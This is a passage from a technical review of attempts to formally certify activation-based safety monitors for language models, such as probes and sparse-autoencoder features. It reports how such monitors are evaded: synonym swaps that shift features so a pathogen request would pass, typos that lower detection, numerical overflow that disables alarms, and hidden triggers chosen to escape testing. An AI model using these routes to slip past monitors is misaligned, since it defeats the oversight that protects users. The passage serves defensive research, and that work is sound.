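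Replacing any token with a different one leads out of the ball, and so does adding or deleting a token, because the ball fixes the prompt's length. For BERT-tiny, each ball thus contains exactly one real prompt. A developer who wants to know how a monitor responds to that prompt can simply run it. (GPT-2's embeddings may have a different scale, so the percentages do not carry over directly.)

The ball covers attackers who can set the embedding vectors directly, which is the threat Zhang and colleagues say they have in mind. An attacker who can only type text can't produce any of the other vectors in the ball.

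Enlarging the ball enough to reach other prompts would be difficult. Even for the closest pair of tokens, the radius would have to be 15 times as large as 0.002. If the gradient changes in proportion to the distance from the original prompt, $R$ grows with the square of the radius, so it would be about 225 times as large.

### Input sets built from paraphrases

Zhang and colleagues also built input sets of another shape from five paraphrases of equal length, with the average embedding as the centre and one generator for each paraphrase. These sets are up to 3,500 times as wide as the ball. In BERT-tiny's first layer, they revealed differences between two heads that had passed every check on the ball. However, a developer could run the five paraphrases directly, and most of the other points are mixtures that no sentence produces.

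Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a set that contains far more real prompts. For each token, they take the smallest convex set that contains the embeddings of all its synonyms, and let every token vary independently. The set therefore includes every combination of synonyms, which is usually too many prompts to run one by one.

They study the features of sparse autoencoders, which developers use as readable labels for what a model is processing. In an autoencoder with ReLU units, a feature is active when $w \cdot h + b > 0$ for the model's activation $h$. A monitor that raises an alarm when one feature is active is therefore a linear probe. Proving that the feature stays active under every rewording of a prompt would prove that the monitor raises an alarm for all of them.

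For GPT-2's layer 6, Ladner and Althoff took the 20 most active features on each original sentence and could prove for only two or three of them that they stay in the top 20. Loose bounds are only part of the reason, because an attack that replaced one word with a synonym reduced the overlap in GPT-2's worst layer to the equivalent of eight or nine shared features out of 20. These one-word changes also altered the model's predicted next token in 21% of cases. In one example, a synonym changed the leading features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, so a monitor that relied on those features would have let the request through.

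These proofs also do not fully connect the prompt to the activation. Verifiers cannot yet propagate the synonym set through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff build a separate set at each layer, the convex hull of activations from perturbed inputs. As with the boxes in the safeNLP benchmark, the activations of a rewording that they did not run may fall outside this set.

Ladner and Althoff also bound how far an autoencoder's reconstruction can be from the model's true activation. Training the autoencoder with verification in mind reduced this bound by about 90% but barely increased the number of features that provably persist. They attribute the small increase to the fragility of GPT-2 itself.

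Synonym sets keep the number of tokens fixed. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) proposes a verification method for decoder-only transformers that also handles changes in input length.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

Another way to make a proof manageable is to work out how the network performs its task and reason about that mechanism. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often describe such a mechanism as a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components that they believe produces a behaviour. They usually test a circuit on sample inputs while holding the other components at fixed values.

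In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan use proofs instead of samples to check that a circuit matches the full network. They join the two into one larger network with a shared input and use α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs differ by at most $\delta$ for every input in a ball. A greedy algorithm starts from the full network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds. They also certify circuits when the removed components can take any values produced by inputs in a chosen set, instead of one fixed value.

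Trying to remove each component once may leave a circuit larger than necessary. Repeating the process until no single removal succeeds gives a *locally minimal* circuit, but removing two components together may still succeed. For example, if a network's output is $x_2$ and the circuit computes $x_2 + x_1 - x_1$ from three components, removing either $x_1$ term alone changes the output, but removing both does not.

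If the output is a monitor's score, proving that the circuit's score never exceeds $t - \delta$ would also prove that the full network's score never exceeds $t$. But establishing $\delta$ already requires a proof about the full network, so the circuit doesn't avoid the problem of scale. The experiments use standard vision models from the verification literature.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an explanation of how a model works to shorten a proof about its performance. They trained one-layer transformers without MLP blocks to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models copy the numbers they attend to, and they attend more to larger numbers. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4.

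Checking all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% across 151 models, and takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A proof that uses the model's structure checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers and accounts for the rest with worst-case arguments. It needs about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.31%. A proof with $2^{21}$ operations guarantees only 70.2%.

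These are global guarantees over real inputs, which none of the work on GPT-2 provides. However, they concern average accuracy, so a guarantee of 95.31% still allows about 787,000 wrong answers. The main obstacle to extending them to larger models is that explanations of those models are incomplete. The unexplained parts look like noise, and a proof has to bound their errors as if they combined in the worst possible way. This can quickly make the bound useless, even if the noise is small in practice.

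*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use compact proofs, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) similarly turns circuits into claims that a solver can check over a finite set of task inputs.

### Bounds on what a model writes

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, work with much larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, but with a single fixed prompt at a time. A language model samples each token at random, so the same prompt can lead to many responses. They bound the probability $p$ that a chosen classifier labels the response harmful. In several experiments, the classifier is just a list of forbidden words.

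The possible responses form a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a partial response is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. Once a partial response is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful. Adding up the probabilities of separate harmful branches therefore gives a lower bound on $p$, even if the search has covered only a small part of the tree.

Nazeri and colleagues use activations to guide the search. They subtract the average activation on harmless responses from the average on harmful ones, and use the resulting direction as a probe, exploring the branches whose activations point along it. If this direction is a poor indicator of harm, the search finds less, but the lower bound remains valid because the proof does not rely on the probe's output.

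For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, the search proved that $p$ is at least $4 \times 10^{-7}$, using about 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful response, which gave only a statistical upper bound of about 5%, at 95% confidence. The method can therefore prove that a risk exists, but a certified monitor needs a proven upper bound, and the one here is only statistical.

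*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads a string and multiplies the weights of its transitions. Algorithms for comparing and checking such automata already exist. The method tabulates a one-layer transformer's output on every string formed by joining two pieces of up to $\theta$ tokens, then searches for a small automaton that reproduces the table.

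The table has a row for every possible piece, so its size grows exponentially with the maximum piece length. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, pieces of up to two tokens already need about 2.5 billion rows. Agarwal and colleagues call this growth a fundamental bottleneck and have not applied the method to a real transformer.

### How the guarantees compare

| Work | Model | Input set | Result |
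|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues, first layer | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Ball around one prompt's embeddings | Analytical bound showing that one token keeps the largest attention weight |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues, later layers | Up to GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | Same | Estimate with a safety factor |
| Ladner and Althoff | GPT-2 and others, one layer at a time | Convex hull of activations from perturbed prompts | Proved bounds on feature overlap and reconstruction error |
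| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | Standard vision models | Balls around images | Proof that a circuit stays within $\delta$ of the network |
| Gross and colleagues | One-layer transformer, 64-token vocabulary | All 16.8 million inputs | Proved minimum accuracy |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-4 | One prompt, random responses | Proved lower bound on harm, statistical upper bound |
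| Agarwal and colleagues | One-layer transformer, in theory only | Strings of limited length | Approximation by an automaton |

None of these results proves that an internal quantity of a pretrained language model stays within bounds for a large set of real prompts. Ladner and Althoff come closest in their choice of input set, and they propose propagating the synonym set through every attention layer and MLP block. Zhang and colleagues' linearization could avoid the errors that build up from layer to layer in this process, but it would need a sound bound on $R$ over a much larger set than the balls they tested.

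## From an unreachable region to a safe model

Suppose a verifier proves that no input in $X$ produces an activation in $F$, for a language model that writes software. The developer would like to conclude that the model will not do some particular harmful thing, such as planting a security hole in a customer's code. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. $F$ contains the activation of every input that leads to the harmful behaviour.
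2. $X$ contains every input that the model will receive in use.
3. The network that runs computes the same activations as the network in the proof.
4. The verifier is right that no input in $X$ produces an activation in $F$.

The reasoning is valid. If the running model planted a security hole in response to some input, that input would belong to $X$ and its activation to $F$, a combination the verifier has ruled out. But the proof supports only premise 4, because the developer chooses $F$ and $X$ before the verifier starts, and the calculation uses no information about what the model goes on to write, what users will type or which program the servers run.

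The argument also applies only to behaviour that the model should never show. Anyone can send a malicious request, so a working probe for malicious requests has a reachable flagged region. For that kind of probe, the useful theorem is that it flags every prompt in a set of harmful prompts. Most of the evidence below comes from such probes, but it is still relevant to premise 1 because it tests whether a probe's boundary marks the property the developer intended.

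### True proofs about the wrong region

A proof that no prompt can reach a flagged region may provide no evidence that the model is safe. In GPT-2 small, normalization limits the length of vectors to about 27.7 before the learned rescaling, so a probe on them with a weight vector of length 1 can never score above about 27.7. If its threshold is 28, no prompt of any length can trigger it. This proof uses none of the model's learned weights, so it would hold equally for a model that sabotaged every program it wrote.

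Lowering the threshold enlarges $F$, which then contains more harmful activations but also more harmless ones. If even one harmless prompt lies in $X$ and reaches $F$, the central claim is false, so even a better verifier could not prove it. The developer needs a boundary with all the harmful activations on one side and all the ordinary ones on the other.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether probes find such a boundary when harmful and legitimate requests share a topic. For example, someone analysing malware after a break-in uses much the same vocabulary as someone who wants to spread it. Schwarz trained probes for five models on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, with thresholds meant to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. On broad test data, the probes ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.6% of the time. On 70 matched pairs, they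 flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The probe for a variant of Llama 3.1 8B flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests, so no input set that includes those 69 could have a certificate.

Other classifiers trained on the same activations raised fewer false alarms but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests, so they violated premise 1 instead. Training directly on matched pairs recovered the distinction for the three models Schwarz tried. The activations therefore contained the relevant information, and the original boundary was in the wrong place.

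Some distinctions are impossible for any probe to make. Gao points out that an activation is a fixed function of what the model has read, so it cannot add information that the text lacks. Two people might send the same request to test a server's defences when only one of them has the owner's permission. Both requests produce the same activation, so $F$ cannot include one and exclude the other.

Probes can also respond to how a case sounds instead of applying a rule. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, studied detectors that check text against written regulations. For example, a rule might require a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the case might describe data kept for 400. When the researchers deleted the rule, shuffled it or replaced it with another, accuracy stayed the same for every probe and guard model (a separate classifier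 that screens a language model's inputs or outputs) they tested. A proof that no input reaches such a probe's flagged region would rule out activations typical of violations in general, whatever rule the developer had written.

The same researchers tested their own probe on eleven kinds of data, each time training it on the other ten. It scored 0.728 on average, where 0.5 is chance, and a model that only counts words and short phrases scored the same. But on the regulatory cases the probe scored 0.783 and word counting only 0.523, so the activations there carry information beyond vocabulary.

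Typing errors can move a harmful prompt out of the flagged region $F$ without changing what it asks for. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious prompts from the activation at the end of the user's message. They added about three typing errors to each message, such as a neighbouring key or a full stop in place of a question mark. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

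A typo rotates the activation at the mistyped token by 43° to 56°, while the final activations of two different prompts typically differ by about 35°. Less than 15% of the rotation remains ten tokens later. This suggests appending a short fixed text after the message, on a separate branch that the user never sees, and reading the activation there, which cut the loss to 0.6 points. One probe that reads the whole message by averaging over all tokens lost only 0.3 points to the original slips, but 16.8 points when every second word contained a typo.

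Better probes can make premise 1 more plausible, but proving it requires a formal definition of the harmful behaviour, like the one for the Audi steering network. For a language model, a developer could define harm as writing a word from a fixed list, then try to prove that the later layers never produce such a word from an activation outside $F$. This is a second verification problem, and attention makes it difficult in all the same ways as the first. The definition is also too narrow, because a model can do a great deal of harm without using any listed word.

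### Which prompts the proof covers

The possible choices of $X$ differ enormously in how many real prompts they contain. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the counts are:

| Input set | Real prompts in it | Examples of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Small ball around one ten-token prompt | Usually 1 | Any change of wording |
| Ten listed choices for each of ten tokens | $10^{10}$ | Unlisted words, most typos, longer sentences |
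| All ten-token prompts | $10^{47}$ | Prompts of any other length |
| All prompts of up to 1,000 tokens | $10^{4701}$ | Longer conversations and documents |

Listed substitutions are a better choice than the small balls used in current work on transformers, because an attacker could type every prompt on the list. For ten tokens, a computer that runs 1,000 prompts per second could try all $10^{10}$ combinations in 116 days. For twenty tokens, it would need about three billion years, so a proof could establish what testing cannot. Even so, the ten-token list contains only one in $10^{37}$ of the possible ten-token prompts.

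A list of synonyms leaves out much of ordinary use. David and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing or grammatical errors. A developer could add typos to $X$, but the set grows quickly. A 100-letter message has some 20 million variants with three typos, if each typo replaces a letter with one of about five neighbouring keys. Some typos also change the number of tokens in a word, which puts the altered prompt outside every set that fixes the number of tokens.

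If $X$ were all prompts up to the model's maximum length, premise 2 would hold almost automatically for a text-only system. The central claim would then also have to hold for every meaningless string of tokens, and attackers search among such strings. For an agent, $X$ must also include the web pages and files it reads and the text it has written.

A developer can enforce premise 2, rather than assume it, with a run-time check that rejects any prompt outside $X$. Checking membership in a list of substitutions takes almost no time. But with any list short enough to write down, the check would reject nearly all users' prompts, so it is practical only for narrow applications, such as a form with a few fixed fields.

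An attacker has no reason to stay inside $X$. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), who work on certified robustness themselves, make this criticism in *Position*. For images, they note, a certificate against small changes to each pixel generally does not cover rotating the picture. They also point out that a classifier can be certified everywhere if it gives the same answer to every input. Publishing certificates could help attackers by showing them which neighbourhoods they need not search. They worry most that users who hear "guaranteed" will leave out other defences, which they call "security theater".

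### Whether the verified network is the one that runs

Servers process prompts in batches of varying size, and the size can affect the rounding. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on 768 probes on three language models. Khatri trained each probe with one batch size and numerical precision, then tested it with others. For probes that read the end of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 such comparisons. The tasks were classifying film reviews and spam, so the figures may differ for safety probes.

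A certificate concerns individual inputs, so average accuracy is the wrong measure. About one in 1,300 individual verdicts (0.076%) changed. In a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size typically moved an activation by 0.5% to 1.3% of its length. Because these are typical changes, they don't establish how large a proof's safety margin has to be.

Rounding can change the text a model generates. Even with the same 16-bit format, changing the batch size had led to different text in a quarter of cases by the twentieth token (a word or word piece). The probes' verdicts differed in 12.9% of cases where the text differed, compared with at most 0.15% where it matched. The probe is still reliable when the text differs, but its input has changed. A certificate for a monitor that runs during generation must therefore cover every continuation the model might write, which again depends on $X$.

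Khatri also found that, in a different 16-bit format, Gemma 3 4B computed activations too large for the format to represent, and every value from the middle layers onwards became "not a number". Under standard computer arithmetic, any test of whether such a value exceeds a threshold comes out false. A monitor that raises an alarm when $s(x) > t$ would therefore raise no alarm on any prompt, regardless of any proof about the ideal network.

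A more routine problem is that every update to the weights can invalidate a certificate. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, presents a mathematical proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems, but a developer who follows that advice has to keep repeating the certificate's proof. Outsiders also need some way to confirm which network the developer verified. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, lists this as an open problem for any proof that has to persuade a regulator or another company. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes whether the verified model matches the implemented system among the main tests of formal evidence.

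Premise 4 is the best supported of the four, because small independent programs can check a verifier's proofs. However, checking these proofs does not improve the choice of $F$ or $X$.

### Proofs or tests

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for formal guarantees. Its proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification in that model. The paper argues that testing cannot replace such a proof, because testers may miss a failure that an adversary later finds. OpenAI and outside experts tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Somebody could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard for testers to detect.

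An activation certificate is much narrower than the guarantees Dalrymple and colleagues want, since it includes no model of the world. But part of the defence of their approach also applies to it. Nora Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, grants that every guarantee is relative to a model, but argues that the model need only be accurate, not exact. For example, a claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the temperature. Every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal one requires writing them down. For a monitor, a proof over listed substitutions would rule out one class of failure, in which some combination of those words pushes the activation into $F$. People could then examine the choice of $F$, the list and the deployed software separately.

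Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars to question how much that achieves. Engineers proved that certain programming faults could not occur, but proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. One commenter replied that Dickson mostly attacks the most ambitious proposals and treats the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues as if it were the same. The Mars example still fits a certified monitor well, except that nobody has estimated how the risk divides among the four premises.

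Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing programs on random inputs, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that networks with billions of weights are far too large for verifiers, and that proofs that treat rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real system. Hatfield-Dodds adds that building a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world, and would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Khatri's results suggest that the claim about rounding is too strong for probes that read a prompt, but the claim about size is consistent with all the results verifiers have achieved on language models so far.

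Sceptics can use statistics to make their argument more precise. If a developer runs 2,995 independent test cases and sees no failure, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The tests run the deployed program at its actual precision, and people can judge the harmful behaviour itself, so this argument does not need premise 1 or premise 3. It needs only a weaker form of premise 2, that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. Zhang and colleagues' method needed 45 minutes for a small ball around one prompt in GPT-2 medium. In that time, a graphics processor could run many thousands of short prompts through the same model. For ordinary use of today's language models, testing clearly provides more assurance for the same computation.

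But independent cases can be scarce. One of Gao's agent benchmarks had only 23 harmless cases for setting a threshold, and limiting false alarms to 10% with 95% confidence requires at least 29.

A proof has a greater advantage over random testing when an adversary chooses the input. Suppose one of the $10^{10}$ combinations in a list of substitutions acts as a hidden trigger. A random sample of 2,995 has about one chance in three million of including it, and the tests would correctly show a tiny failure rate. If the trigger produced an activation in $F$, no sound method could certify the whole list. This is the strongest reason to want a certificate, but it depends on premise 1, because whoever plants a trigger can also try to keep its activation out of $F$.

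Supporters of formal methods do not claim such proofs are now available for the largest models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", but says current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the agency's programme is moving towards general tools for mathematical assurance, with a formally verified firewall as a possible first demonstration. By May 2026, Ammann's programme thesis had made cybersecurity the initial focus.

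Proofs about ordinary software have become far easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports machine-written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. But Keles (2026) cautions in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that verified systems can still have bugs. Easier proofs would help with a monitor's fourth premise and with repeating the proof after each update, but they would not help anyone decide where to put $F$. A programmer can state precisely that a library never reads outside its own memory, but a probe's flagged region comes from labelled examples, and nobody can yet write down the property those examples are meant to represent.
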